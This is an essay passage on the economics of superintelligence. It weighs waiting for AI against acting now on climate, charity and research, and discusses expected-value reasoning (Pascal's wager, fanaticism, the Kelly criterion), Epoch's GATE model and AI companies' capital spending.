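But researchers can start now and switch methods when something better comes along, whereas a starship's technology stays fixed once it leaves (Kennedy 2013). Suppose a project would take people ten years and a superintelligence one year, and that h is 10%. Waiting for the superintelligence takes 11 years on average. Starting now and switching if it arrives takes about seven, even if all the earlier work turns out to be useless. At Kokotajlo's 33%, however, starting now brings the average finish forward by only about two months, which may not justify the salaries.

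Kennedy's calculation relies on a known rate of growth, and he also argues, in a passage quoted by the interstellar flight site Centauri Dreams, that it would be wrong to delay in the hope that a single discovery will beat that rate. Patel and Kokotajlo could fairly answer that they are extrapolating from measured progress in AI, but the measurements go back only a few years and the sceptics interpret them differently.

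Space travel is a poor model for many human problems because a star stays where it is while the crew waits. An epidemic spreads, so a year's delay can leave a far larger problem to solve with the better tool, and no later cure helps people who have died waiting for it. When deciding whether to wait on such problems, we have to count the harm done in the meantime as well as the lost time.

### The climate version

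Climate change gets worse while the world waits for superintelligence. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, argued at a summit in Washington in October 2024 that the world would miss its climate goals anyway, because it is not organised to meet them, and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than hold AI back. Sam Altman's 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* lists fixing the climate among the triumphs that AI will eventually make commonplace. Donovan, the former White House official, disagrees with them.

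Schmidt's premise is not enough to support his conclusion. Harm from warming increases with each tonne of carbon dioxide, so missing a target narrowly is better than missing it badly. People emit roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2021 that every trillion tonnes adds about 0.45°C. If h is 10%, the average wait is ten years, and emissions at that rate would add nearly 0.2°C. With Kokotajlo's 33%, they would add only about 0.05°C. In both cases, warming would continue after superintelligence arrives, until someone has built whatever it designs.

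A superintelligence might also find a cheap way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, and investing in AI looks best if it does. In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Vinding doubts that intelligence can transform energy so easily. Most machines and power plants already reach 15 to 40% of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so engineers could not double their efficiency more than a couple of times. That limits the savings from better engines, but it is weak evidence about how cheap clean electricity or carbon removal could become.

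A climate funder who expects superintelligence soon has reason to spend more on repairing methane leaks and less on research into a new reactor that could not open for twenty years. Methane breaks down in about a decade, so cutting it slows warming quickly. At an h of 10%, the reactor would have only a 14% chance of opening before superintelligence arrived.

### Whether charities should leave other causes to AI

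In 2025, effective altruists, who try to find where money does the most good, debated a broader version of this. Some argued that if superintelligence is coming and people manage to align it, it will deal with global health, pandemics and animal welfare, so there is no need to spend money on those causes now. They would spend the money on making AI safe instead, because a misaligned system could kill everyone. Jaan Tallinn gives a similar reason for putting AI risk ahead of biological risk.

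One reply is that even if AI were certain to end all disease in five years, many children would die of malaria before then, and donations could save some of them. Another is that donors should hedge in case superintelligence is decades away or does not work. A third is that so many people already work on AI that another donor may not make it arrive sooner or turn out better, while another donor to a malaria charity clearly buys more nets.

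Defenders answer that nobody knows whether alignment will succeed, so safety work is still more urgent than bed nets. That may be right, but the argument no longer depends on the claim that AI will cure malaria anyway. If alignment fails, AI will not cure malaria, and if alignment is likely to succeed without further help, extra safety money achieves little. A net protects a child for most of the next three years in either case. Defenders need to show that a dollar spent on safety improves the odds of alignment enough to do more good than a dollar spent on nets.

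Bed nets are an easy case because they pay off quickly. In a paper published by the research group Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse are more concerned with work that must be done before superintelligence arrives but pays off mostly afterwards. They reject the view that aligned AI could solve every remaining problem. For example, a small group might use AI short of superintelligence to seize a government, and would then control the more powerful systems that might have undone the coup. Treaties can take years to negotiate, however clever the advisers are. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and the last major agreement on outer space has stood for nearly sixty years.

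Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will build superintelligence first. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it, so they might agree in advance to share. Once one of them had superintelligence, it would have little reason to sign. The formula's discount does not apply to such an agreement, because its benefits would begin at about the time superintelligence arrives, when the benefits of an obsolete project would end. A higher h makes the agreement more urgent because it leaves less time to negotiate.

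Funders can also prepare other causes to use superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest collecting good data in a field, framing its questions precisely and removing rules that keep officials from using advanced AI. A malaria charity that took this advice would keep buying nets, and might also fund the mosquito surveys and patient records that a future system would need to design something better.

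## Weighing a very large prize against a small chance of winning it

Early arrival is only one of several things that must go right for a private investor to make money from superintelligence. The obvious way to combine these conditions is to give each a probability and multiply the prize by all of them.

### An estimate of 2%

The Substack essay *Will all this AI investment pay off?* makes this calculation for AGI. It responds to a disagreement between a hedge fund manager, who thought AI revenues were far too small to justify the spending, and someone who thought AGI would be valuable enough to justify any amount of spending. A technology that automates all human labour might be worth $1 quadrillion, or $10 quadrillion. According to the essay, five conditions have to hold for investors to collect that value. The last column below gives the overall chance if each condition were certain and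 the other probabilities stayed the same.

| Condition | Probability | Reason given | Overall chance if certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by 2040, from today's companies | 70% | Investors' patience will run out by then | 2.9% |
| The investor backs the right company | 20% | There are about five leading laboratories | 10.1% |
| AGI does not cause human extinction | 80% | Middle of the estimates the author finds reasonable | 2.5% |
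| Money still matters afterwards | 90% | Manhattan will still have too few townhouses | 2.2% |
| The owners may keep enough of the value | 20% | No government would let one company's shareholders take nearly everything | 10.1% |

The product is 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 2%. At that chance, a successful investment has to return about $50 per dollar for the investor to break even on average. If a trillion-dollar investment returned a quadrillion dollars when it succeeded, that would be $1,000 per dollar, or about $20 on average after counting the chance of failure, which is far more than any power plant returns.

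Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have little effect on the overall estimate, though they take up most of the public argument. Certainty that it will arrive by 2040 would raise the estimate only from 2% to 2.9%. Picking the right company and getting paid matter much more. Small errors also compound, so adding ten percentage points to every factor gives 6.5%, and subtracting ten gives 0.3%.

Multiplying is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have been met. The last 20% has to mean 20% of the cases in which AGI has arrived, the investor has backed the right company, and people and money still exist. If the two 20% conditions were independent, both would hold 4% of the time. If they always held together, both would hold 20% of the time and the overall chance would be 10%. If they never held together, the overall chance would be zero. Meeting one condition could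 make the other more or less likely. A laboratory with a long lead is easier to pick out in advance and has no close competitor to force down its prices, but a government would also be more likely to tax it heavily or take it over. Early arrival and survival may be linked too, since a short race leaves less time to make the system safe. If the chance of survival is 60% when AGI comes by 2040, the overall chance falls to 1.5%.

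The 2% is a rough guess, and some people would refuse to put a number on such things. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* points out that economists use the word "risk" for probabilities they can quantify, and that insurers struggle to price the dangers of AI because the evidence is thin. But an investor who declines to guess still has to put the money somewhere. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*. The shuttle's engineers had no large statistical trials to go on when they warned against launching it, but someone still had to decide whether to launch.

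### Pascal's wager

None of these estimates would matter if the prize were infinite. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to bet on God even if God probably doesn't exist. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, set out the calculation. Let p be the probability that God exists. Wagering for God then brings infinite happiness, and every other outcome has some finite value. If f is the value of a pious life in a world without God, the expected value of wagering is

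p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f = ∞

Any positive p will do, because a billionth of infinity is still infinity. Not wagering has a finite expected value, so it loses.

AI investors have made the comparison themselves. *Infinity Missions*, an October 2024 essay in the business newsletter Not Boring, described the race to AGI as a close copy of Pascal's wager, because investing has practically infinite upside, staying out has practically infinite downside, and the cost if AGI proves impossible is finite. The essay quotes the investor Gavin Baker, who said the heads of Meta, Microsoft and Google were "not even thinking about ROI" (return on investment) because the people who control these companies believe they are racing to create a "Digital God". According to Baker, Google's co-founder Larry Page has evidently told colleagues many times that he would rather go bankrupt than lose.

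However, Baker values the Digital God at tens or hundreds of trillions of dollars, and the essay says it uses infinity loosely. If the prize is $100 trillion, a company that spends $1 trillion needs a 1% chance of winning all of it to break even, so the probability still matters. *Smuggled Infinities* gives a name to this kind of reasoning, in which someone assumes an unlimited benefit or cost without saying so, and any extreme action then looks justified. The essay finds this reasoning in both promises of an AI utopia and warnings of extinction.

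An infinite prize is also a poor reason to invest everything, because even a small chance of winning it has infinite expected value. Hájek has objected that someone who tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads still has an infinite expected value, as does someone who wagers only if a particular ticket wins a million-ticket lottery. Similarly, an investor who bought one AI share and spent the rest on power plants would have the same infinite expected return as an investor who sold a house to buy more shares.

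Mathematicians can avoid this by using number systems in which half of an infinite prize is worth less than the whole, so a larger chance of the prize is better than a smaller one. *Surreal Decisions* (2021) does so with the surreal numbers, which include many sizes of infinity. But the probabilities then matter again, and the paper concludes that if there are several possible gods, the right bet depends on how likely the bettor thinks each one is.

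Denis Diderot raised the problem of rival gods when he replied to Pascal that "An imam could say just the same", a line that The New Republic's *Adopt AI or Die?* applies to today's enthusiasm for AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* suggest a rival that isn't a god, a pleasure machine that gives everyone infinite happiness, whatever they believe. Not Boring lists space settlement and longer life as infinite prizes alongside AGI. If all three are infinite, the size of the prize gives no reason to prefer AGI. A believer can answer that superintelligence is the most likely route to the other two. That may well be right, but it is a claim about probabilities and needs evidence.

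The chance of a prize can also come with a chance of infinite loss. One reader of the Not Boring essay redrew its diagram so that investing in AGI could produce either a benevolent god, worth plus infinity, or a wrathful one, worth minus infinity. The sum of the two is undefined. As Christian Tarsney notes in *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), an option with some chance of each is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to any other option, so the calculation can't help an investor choose.

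*Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, by the philosopher Derek Leben, starts with the argument that AI might destroy humanity, an infinite loss that no finite benefit could justify. Leben then adds that humanity might also die out because it never built a superintelligence to protect itself. He holds that the two infinite losses cancel, leaving only finite benefits, such as an end to poverty and disease, which favor building AI. This doesn't work with ordinary infinities. Building and not building both have an expected value of minus infinity, and adding a finite benefit doesn't change that, so the options are tied. With surreal numbers, the better option is the one less likely to lead to extinction, and the finite benefits matter only if the two probabilities are exactly equal.

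### Very large finite prizes

Replacing infinity with a huge finite number avoids these paradoxes. It can also support nearly the same argument, as Hájek and Jackson point out, because the prize only has to be large enough to persuade the most sceptical person in the audience. If that person gives superintelligence a one-in-a-million chance of paying off, a prize worth more than a million times the stake is enough. For a trillion-dollar stake, that is a quintillion dollars, more than eight thousand times what the world now produces in a year. A shareholder is unlikely ever to receive that much, but a charitable funder who counts all the happy lives that might exist in the distant future can easily reach such numbers.

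*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) shows how this reasoning can be exploited. A mugger without a gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him with magic. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger can and will do so is one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet's contents are worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal puts no limit on the value of happy days, so his expected gain is nearly 100 days, and he hands over the wallet. The same trick works on anyone who reasons like Pascal, because the mugger can offset any doubt by raising the offer.

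Investing in superintelligence is not like paying the mugger if the chance of success is 2%. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* makes this point about the danger of extinction, which people who work on AI safety often put at 10% or more. People reason about chances of 1% all the time, and that is about the chance that a random person has red hair. In the essay's view, reasoning goes wrong at chances like one in a billion, partly because of the optimiser's curse. Every estimate of a project's value contains errors, and the project with the highest estimate is likely to be one that was overestimated. The errors are larger when the projects are more speculative, so the top project will fall further short of its estimate.

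A small donor may face such chances, though. An investor who owns a share gets paid if the company succeeds, whether or not the investor's money helped, but a donor is buying only the difference the gift makes. In the earlier invented example, a billion dollars raised the chance of success by 0.0005 percentage points. At that rate, a gift of $1,000 would raise it by one in 200 billion.

In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Patrick Kaczmarek thinks people may ignore outcomes that are possible only in theories they hardly believe, but not outcomes that are merely very unlikely. He compares the mugger, whose offer depends on magic, with a warlord who will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in a week's time. Both offers are extremely unlikely to pay off, but most people would give their pocket change to the warlord and not to the mugger. Snow in Los Angeles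 fits our understanding of how the world works, while magic would force us to abandon it. By this test superintelligence looks more like the snow, because it would extend abilities that AI systems already have. Some of the prizes that people attach to it, such as conscious life that continues forever, are closer to the magic.

### Fanaticism and its defenders

Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to hold that any chance of a prize, however small, is better than a certain modest good if the prize is large enough. The standard way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on value. If no outcome can be worth more than 1,000 times the sure thing, a chance below one in 1,000 is never worth taking over the sure thing. *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* reports an argument for such a limit by the game theorist Robert Aumann, which is that without one, there would be some prize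 for which a person should give up a long and happy life and accept almost certain death on an operating table. A limit of 1,000 would still allow a 2% bet on a prize worth 50 times the stake, so it weakens the mugger's case more than the AI investor's.

But limits also have odd consequences. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying man with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999. This seems a good trade, and so does the next one, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the man holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and he dies that night. He should have stopped somewhere, but wherever he stops, he gives up ten times as many years to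 avoid a 0.1% reduction in his chances. The only alternative is to say that each trade can be an improvement even though the last ticket is worse than the first.

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts the extreme trade. In his main example, a donor with $2,000 can either buy bed nets that will certainly save one life or fund speculative physics research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. He agrees that choosing the research seems absurd, but thinks our intuitions about small chances are unreliable. In one experiment, people would pay nothing to insure themselves against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

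Wilkinson also argues that the alternatives are worse. Suppose a donor would rather have a 90% chance of saving two lives than save one for certain. It seems that the donor should make the same choice if every life became a billion lives. With an upper limit on value, the choice may reverse, because the second billion adds little once the first has nearly reached the limit. And if the limit applies to all the good in history, happy lives in ancient Egypt have used up some of the room below it, so a donor choosing between bed nets and AI research would have reason to find out how many such lives there were.

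The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel draws a different lesson from the devil's tickets. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), he treats expected-value reasoning as a tool that people may set aside when the values are so large that it stops working. This seems reasonable for one-in-a-quadrillion chances, though it leaves open where that point is. An investor with a 2% chance of a thousandfold return can probably still use expected value.

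### How much to stake

If each dollar invested in superintelligence returns $20 on average, an investor who maximises expected wealth should stake everything, even with a 98% chance of losing it all. Most people would stake less. In 1956, John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published a simple rule for deciding how much to stake.

The rule applies to someone who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. A logarithm rises by the same amount whenever wealth doubles, so going from $1 million to $2 million is worth as much to this investor as going from $2 million to $4 million. Suppose a bet wins with probability p and pays odds of b to 1, so that a winning dollar comes back with b dollars of profit and a losing dollar is gone. If the investor stakes a fraction f of all wealth, winning multiplies wealth by 1 + bf and losing multiplies it by 1 − f. The investor therefore wants the f that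 maximises

p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

At the best f, staking slightly more adds as much in the winning case as it costs in the losing case, once each is weighted by its probability:

pb/(1 + bf) = (1 − p)/(1 − f)

Multiplying out and solving for f gives

f = p − (1 − p)/b

The second term is always positive, so the best stake is never more than p. If the formula gives a negative number, the investor should invest nothing.

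| Odds | Average return per dollar staked, p = 2% | Best share of wealth to stake |
|---|---|---|
| 49 to 1 | $1 | 0 |
| 100 to 1 | $2.02 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 to 1 | $20 | 1.9% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | $20,000 | Just under 2% |

The prize in the fourth row is a thousand times larger than in the third, but the stake is only a tenth of a percentage point higher. Even an infinite prize would not raise the stake above 2%. In the 98% of cases where the bet fails, a larger prize doesn't help the investor, and only the wealth they have left matters.

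Spreading the money makes a bigger difference. Suppose five laboratories each have a 2% chance of paying $1,000 per dollar, and at most one of them can win. An investor who splits the stake equally among them has a 10% chance of receiving $200 per dollar. The average return is still $20 per dollar, but the best stake rises from 1.9% of wealth to about 9.5%.

The 2% ceiling applies only if a failed stake is worthless. If it still returned 50 cents on the dollar, because the chips and lesser AI products had some value, the ceiling would be 4%. The formula also assumes that money outside the bet earns nothing. If that money could earn a profit elsewhere, such as in a power plant, the best stake in superintelligence would be smaller, but the ceiling would be the same.

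Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, debating whether the rule applies to AI, distinguished two reasons for following it. The first is that some people's satisfaction may rise with the logarithm of their wealth, in which case the rule maximises their expected satisfaction. The second is that a gambler who faces the same bet repeatedly and always stakes the Kelly fraction will almost certainly end up richer than one who always stakes some other fraction. The second reason is weak here because superintelligence will presumably arrive only once. An investor who valued every dollar equally should still stake everything on this one bet.

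A society comes closer to valuing every dollar equally. If the American government loses $10 billion, the cost is about $30 per person, which hardly changes what another dollar is worth to anyone. A society can also make many bets. If it funds a hundred independent projects that each have a 2% chance of success, there is an 87% chance that at least one succeeds. Wilkinson defends fanaticism in ethics with the similar idea that one person may never see a long shot succeed, but if countless people take separate long shots, some of those will succeed.

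Bets on rival AI companies are not separate in this way, because they all fail if AGI does not arrive by 2040. On the Substack essay's figures, backing all five laboratories removes the risk of picking the wrong one, but raises the chance of being paid only from 2% to 10%. A society doesn't need its investors to be paid. It needs only for AGI to arrive and for people to survive, which has a 56% chance. Pooling bets does not protect against a catastrophe that would hit everyone.

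A charitable funder can take more risk for another reason. A malaria charity's patients depend on the total that all donors give, not on any one donor's wealth. Suppose the value of that total rises with its logarithm, and the Kelly rule sets the stake on a long shot at 1.9% of it. A foundation that holds 1% of the money could then stake everything it has, as long as the others keep funding bed nets. If every foundation reasoned this way without checking what the others were doing, they would stake the entire total, with a 98% chance of leaving nothing for bed nets.

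## How much to spend, and what the next dollar buys

The Kelly rule assumes that the odds stay the same however much people stake. In most real projects the odds get worse as spending grows, because investors fund the most promising work first and later projects compete for the same engineers, chips and electricity. Companies already spend about a trillion dollars a year on data centres and chips, so the case for adding to that depends on what a little more would achieve.

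### The case for spending trillions more

The best-developed argument for far more spending comes from *GATE*, Epoch AI's model of the world economy. In the model, an imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary capital such as factories, computer hardware, and research that makes hardware and software more efficient. Hardware and efficiency together determine how much useful computing the world has. The planner uses part of that computing to train more capable AI, which raises the share of tasks AI can do, and the rest to run the trained systems as digital workers. Those workers raise output, and the planner can reinvest the gains in more computing. The planner chooses these allocations to give people the most valuable stream of consumption over time.

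With the default settings, this planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output, according to Potlogea and Ho. The figure is so high because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year in wages. If AI could do all of that work, and if that were worth $50 trillion a year, bringing full automation forward by about ten minutes would repay an extra billion dollars of investment.

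Potlogea and Ho tried making the planner less optimistic. First they had it treat each dollar of AI research as if it did only ten cents' worth of work, to imitate companies that capture little of the benefit. This barely changed the planner's spending in 2025. When they also assumed a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks, its spending fell to about 15% of world output, still far above actual spending. They suggest that real investors may fear future regulation and taxes, worry about the cost of automating physical work, or copy one another, but they admit they can't fully explain the gap.

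The $25 trillion figure is hard to take literally. When Epoch released *GATE* in March 2025, it gave a similar result, nearly $20 trillion a year, as an example of an unrealistic prediction, and attributed it to the lack of robots in the model. The model also ignores shortages of training data, and its planner has no competitors. Some omissions work in the other direction, since AI in the model doesn't speed up research outside computing.

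More seriously, the model leaves out any risk that the AI system will do harm, including catastrophic harm. Its planner either knows that full automation is possible or, at worst, thinks automation may stop at 30% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho say that readers should weigh their result against the harms of AI development.

Even this planner uses three quarters of output for other things, because people want to consume in the meantime, digital workers need buildings and machines, and hardware gets more expensive when the planner buys too much at once. But the 24% it invests in AI is about as much as the world now invests in everything, and the planner takes resources away from ordinary capital to fund it. If "spare money" means whatever people don't consume, GATE comes fairly close to supporting the dominance claim, but only by assuming away most of the reasons to doubt it.

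### What one more billion buys

In GATE, each tenfold increase in training makes the same additional share of tasks automatable, so each further percentage point costs more than the last. Dario Amodei described a similar pattern at AI companies in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. A company that raises its training budget from $50 billion to $70 billion gets 1.4 times as much training. If performance rises with the logarithm of training, that buys the same improvement as going from $5 billion to $7 billion, at ten times the cost.

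We can use this to estimate roughly how much sooner superintelligence would arrive if someone spent another billion dollars. Suppose it arrives when the world's stock of AI computing capacity reaches some threshold, and that a quarter of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Amodei estimates that the industry builds about three times as much capacity each year as the year before. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports an estimate by the analysts TrendForce that nine big cloud companies in the United States and China will spend $957 billion on capital projects in 2026. An extra billion would therefore add about 0.1% to that year's new capacity.

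| When superintelligence would otherwise arrive | How much an extra $1 billion in 2026 brings it forward |
|---|---|
| Almost at once | 6 hours |
| In one year | 90 minutes |
| In two years | 22 minutes |
| In three years | 6 minutes |
| In five years | 21 seconds |

A society that needs ten minutes to break even should spend the extra billion if superintelligence is two years away, but not if it is three. The effect shrinks this quickly mainly because other people keep spending, so any one billion is a smaller share of the total. The estimate undervalues research, since a good idea doesn't wear out the way a chip does. It also overstates the benefit by assuming that the extra billion buys as much computing as the average billion.

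Shortages make the last chips cost more than the average ones. GATE represents this with a formula in which x is the hardware added in a year divided by the existing stock. The last unit then costs

(1 + ax)^(χ−1)

times the normal price, where a and χ set how soon and how sharply shortages raise costs. Epoch considers values of χ above 2. Take a = 1 and χ = 3 as an illustration. To triple the stock while replacing the quarter that wears out, the industry has to add 2.25 times the existing stock. The last unit then costs 10.6 times the normal price and the average unit 4.9 times, so an extra billion buys less than half as much as the average billion. The 22 minutes in the table fall to about ten, which only just breaks even.

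Company reports show signs of such shortages. Meta raised its 2026 spending forecast by $10 billion in April, giving higher component prices as the main reason, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Money can't relieve such shortages quickly because a new chip factory takes about two years from the start of construction to production. Until then, extra spending mostly raises the price of existing chips.

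Competition can make a dollar worth spending for a company but useless to society. Suppose five companies compete for a $10 trillion prize that one of them will win whatever they spend, and that each company's chance is its share of the total spending. Each has a reason to spend up to $1.6 trillion, because until then another dollar raises its expected winnings by more than a dollar. Together they spend $8 trillion to decide who gets the prize. Real AI companies also make different discoveries and push one another to work faster, which means much of their spending isn't wasted in this way. But a competitor's spending can give a company a reason to spend more without giving anyone else much reason to want it to. When Amodei asked Patel whether a trillion dollars of computing a year would achieve much more than $300 billion, Patel answered that it would if a competitor was buying a trillion.

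A charitable funder gets a clearer answer, because it has unusually good uses for its money. On the two-year line of the table, a gift of $1 million brings superintelligence forward by 1.3 seconds. About 60 million people die each year, roughly two every second. Even if superintelligence ended all deaths on the day it arrived, the gift would save two or three people, or about 40 if superintelligence were about to arrive. At $4,000 per life, twice the cost in Wilkinson's bed net example, the same gift to a malaria charity would save 250. A funder who cares mostly about people in the distant future may reject this comparison, but a few seconds matter even less over millions of years.

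### What companies reveal by spending so much

Wachter and Wachter, a finance professor and an investment professional, work backwards from what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spend to what their managers must believe. The five companies spent $155 billion on capital projects in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. In June 2026, the forecast for that year was $755 billion, and Wachter and Wachter estimated $1,090 billion for 2027. GATE's optimal investment for 2025 was more than 60 times what the five companies spent that year.

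Their plans had grown by the autumn. The first four expected to spend about $730 billion in 2026, and Oracle expected to spend $92.5 billion in its financial year ending May 2027, according to the German stock-market article *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht*. Fitzgerald counts over $210 billion of spending by the first four in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Bank of America expects the big cloud companies to spend as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

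| Source | Companies | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and Wachter, June | Five American | $755 billion | $1,090 billion |
| *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht*, autumn | The same five | About $823 billion | – |
| Bank of America, in LaC News24 | Big cloud companies | – | Up to $1,163 billion |
| TrendForce, in Telecompaper | Nine American and Chinese | $957 billion | Over $1,500 billion |

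Wachter and Wachter assume that the AI sector's output Y depends on its capital K and its productivity z:

Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

Each extra dollar of capital adds less than the one before. If investors require a return of 15% a year and equipment loses 25% of its value a year, a company should keep buying capital until the last dollar earns 40 cents a year. If it bought twice that much, the last dollar would earn only about 25 cents, which would cover the equipment's loss in value but leave nothing for investors. The average dollar would still produce 76 cents of output a year, so a manager who looked only at the average could easily miss the mistake.

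In this model, the best amount of capital is proportional to productivity. If productivity multiplies by m, the companies want m times as much capital as before. Spending of $155 billion in 2022, if it just replaced a quarter of the equipment, implies a starting stock of $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 the companies then had to enlarge this stock m times and keep replacing what wore out, at a total cost of

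620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25m)

billion dollars. Setting this equal to the $2,452 billion of actual and forecast spending gives an m of about 2.7. With the autumn figures for 2026 and Bank of America's for 2027, it would be about 2.8.

So if managers are investing sensibly, they must believe that AI has made this capital about 2.7 times as productive. They could be wrong. Wachter and Wachter mention the fibre-optic cables that telephone companies laid in the late 1990s for customers who never came. They also warn that companies in a race may each count on winning the same customers. If each company is assumed to expect to be the only survivor, the implied productivity jumps still range from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so a race doesn't by itself explain the spending. But a race could still mean that the companies' expectations can't all come true.

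The 2.7-fold jump alone doesn't produce explosive growth, because the AI sector started at about 3% of the economy. Wachter and Wachter allow for two more jumps of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030, each with a 50% probability, which they chose to represent maximum uncertainty.

| Further jumps | Probability | Extra output by 2030 | AI's share of output | AI investment a year afterwards |
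|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

If no further jump comes, companies would want to invest only $441 billion a year, far less than they are spending in 2026. Productivity would still be 2.7 times higher than before the boom, but suppliers that had expanded to meet demand would lose much of that demand.

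### When the value becomes infinite

The same model has a point at which an AI company would be worth an infinite amount. Let r be the return that investors require, p the yearly chance of another jump, and e^ξ the size of the jump, here 2.7. The company's value is finite only if

1 + r > (1 − p) + p × e^ξ

The right-hand side is next year's expected productivity as a multiple of this year's. Subtracting 1 from both sides gives r > p(e^ξ − 1), so investors must discount future profits faster than they expect them to grow. Otherwise the discounted profits never shrink over time, their sum is infinite, and an investor would buy the shares at any price. The sum becomes infinite when the annual chance of a jump reaches 8.9% if r is 15%, or 5.9% if r is 10%. Wachter and Wachter infer a long-run chance of about 4% from share prices, which implies growth of about 7% a year, low enough to keep the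 value finite at either discount rate.

Demand for chips would stay limited beyond that point, even though demand for shares would be unlimited. At a 50% yearly chance of a jump, expected productivity grows by about 85% a year, far past the limit. Yet in the model, this chance raises the amount of capital worth owning in 2029 only from about $1.7 trillion to $3.0 trillion. A chip bought for next year still has to earn its cost from next year's work, and the company can buy more when productivity rises. To keep values finite, Wachter and Wachter let the 50% chance last for only two years. Their model therefore shows that a project can have infinite total value even when most of the possible spending on it would be wasted.

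The prospect of further jumps also affects other investments through interest rates. People who expect to be richer have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher interest. In the extreme case where AI has become the whole economy, and if investors are moderately risk-averse, the safe interest rate rises from 3.6% to 4.2%. The value of a safe project that pays $1 a year forever then falls from about $27.50 to $24, even if AI never makes the project obsolete. The equity premium, the extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds, rises from 0.4% to 3.5%, because shares would pay most when their owners were already rich. With AI at only 8% of output, neither the safe rate nor the premium changes much.

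### Waiting for prices to fall

A buyer who wants a particular AI capability may do better to wait. In September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 a year from now. Other estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold.

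Suppose a purchase costs C today and then brings a benefit of b a year for good. Waiting a little longer loses some of the benefit but reduces the cost. If g is the rate at which the cost falls, the best time to buy is when

C = b/(r + g)

If prices fall 13-fold each year, g is about 2.6. With r at 4%, a buyer should wait until the purchase would pay for itself in less than five months, or in about ten months if prices fall only 3-fold a year.

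This is good advice for a hospital that wants AI to write its letters. Models that run on a single consumer graphics chip catch up with the best models within about a year, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, so the hospital could soon do the work on its own computers. A company that spent money to be first therefore has about a year to earn back what it spent on getting ahead.

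Falling prices are a weaker reason to delay spending on superintelligence itself. Prices fall because people pay for better chips and software, and if everyone waited, the fall would slow or stop. In *GATE*, efficiency improves only as fast as research spending allows. Someone who buys chips now also gets some of the later improvement, because better software makes old chips more useful, though better hardware helps only those who buy new chips. A small investor can wait for others to fund this progress, but society as a whole has to fund it itself.

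### Why Amodei did not buy a trillion dollars of computing

Amodei told Patel that "a country of geniuses in a data center" would probably exist within one to three years, and that he was 90% sure it would exist within ten. Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying as much computing power as it could get. A system with the abilities of a Nobel laureate could earn trillions of dollars, so Anthropic seemed to be spending far too little if Amodei expected one so soon.

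Amodei's answer was about timing. Anthropic's annual revenue had grown about tenfold a year and stood at around $10 billion at the start of 2026. A data centre takes a year or two to build or reserve, so the company had to decide then how much computing to have at the end of 2027. If revenue kept growing tenfold, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion a year later. On that forecast, Anthropic could order $1 trillion of computing a year for five years. But it would have to pay whether or not the customers came, and Amodei said even $800 billion in revenue would bankrupt it.

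| Growth from $10 billion | Revenue at the end of 2027 | Shortfall on a $1 trillion bill |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $1,000 billion | None |
| Ninefold a year | $810 billion | $190 billion |
| Fivefold a year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

Even ninefold annual growth would produce roughly the shortfall that Amodei fears. He is also less sure about customers than about the technology. He thinks trillions in revenue could follow the country of geniuses by one or two years, or possibly five. Even a working vaccine can take a long time to reach everyone, and health workers are still trying to eradicate polio about seventy years after the first vaccine.

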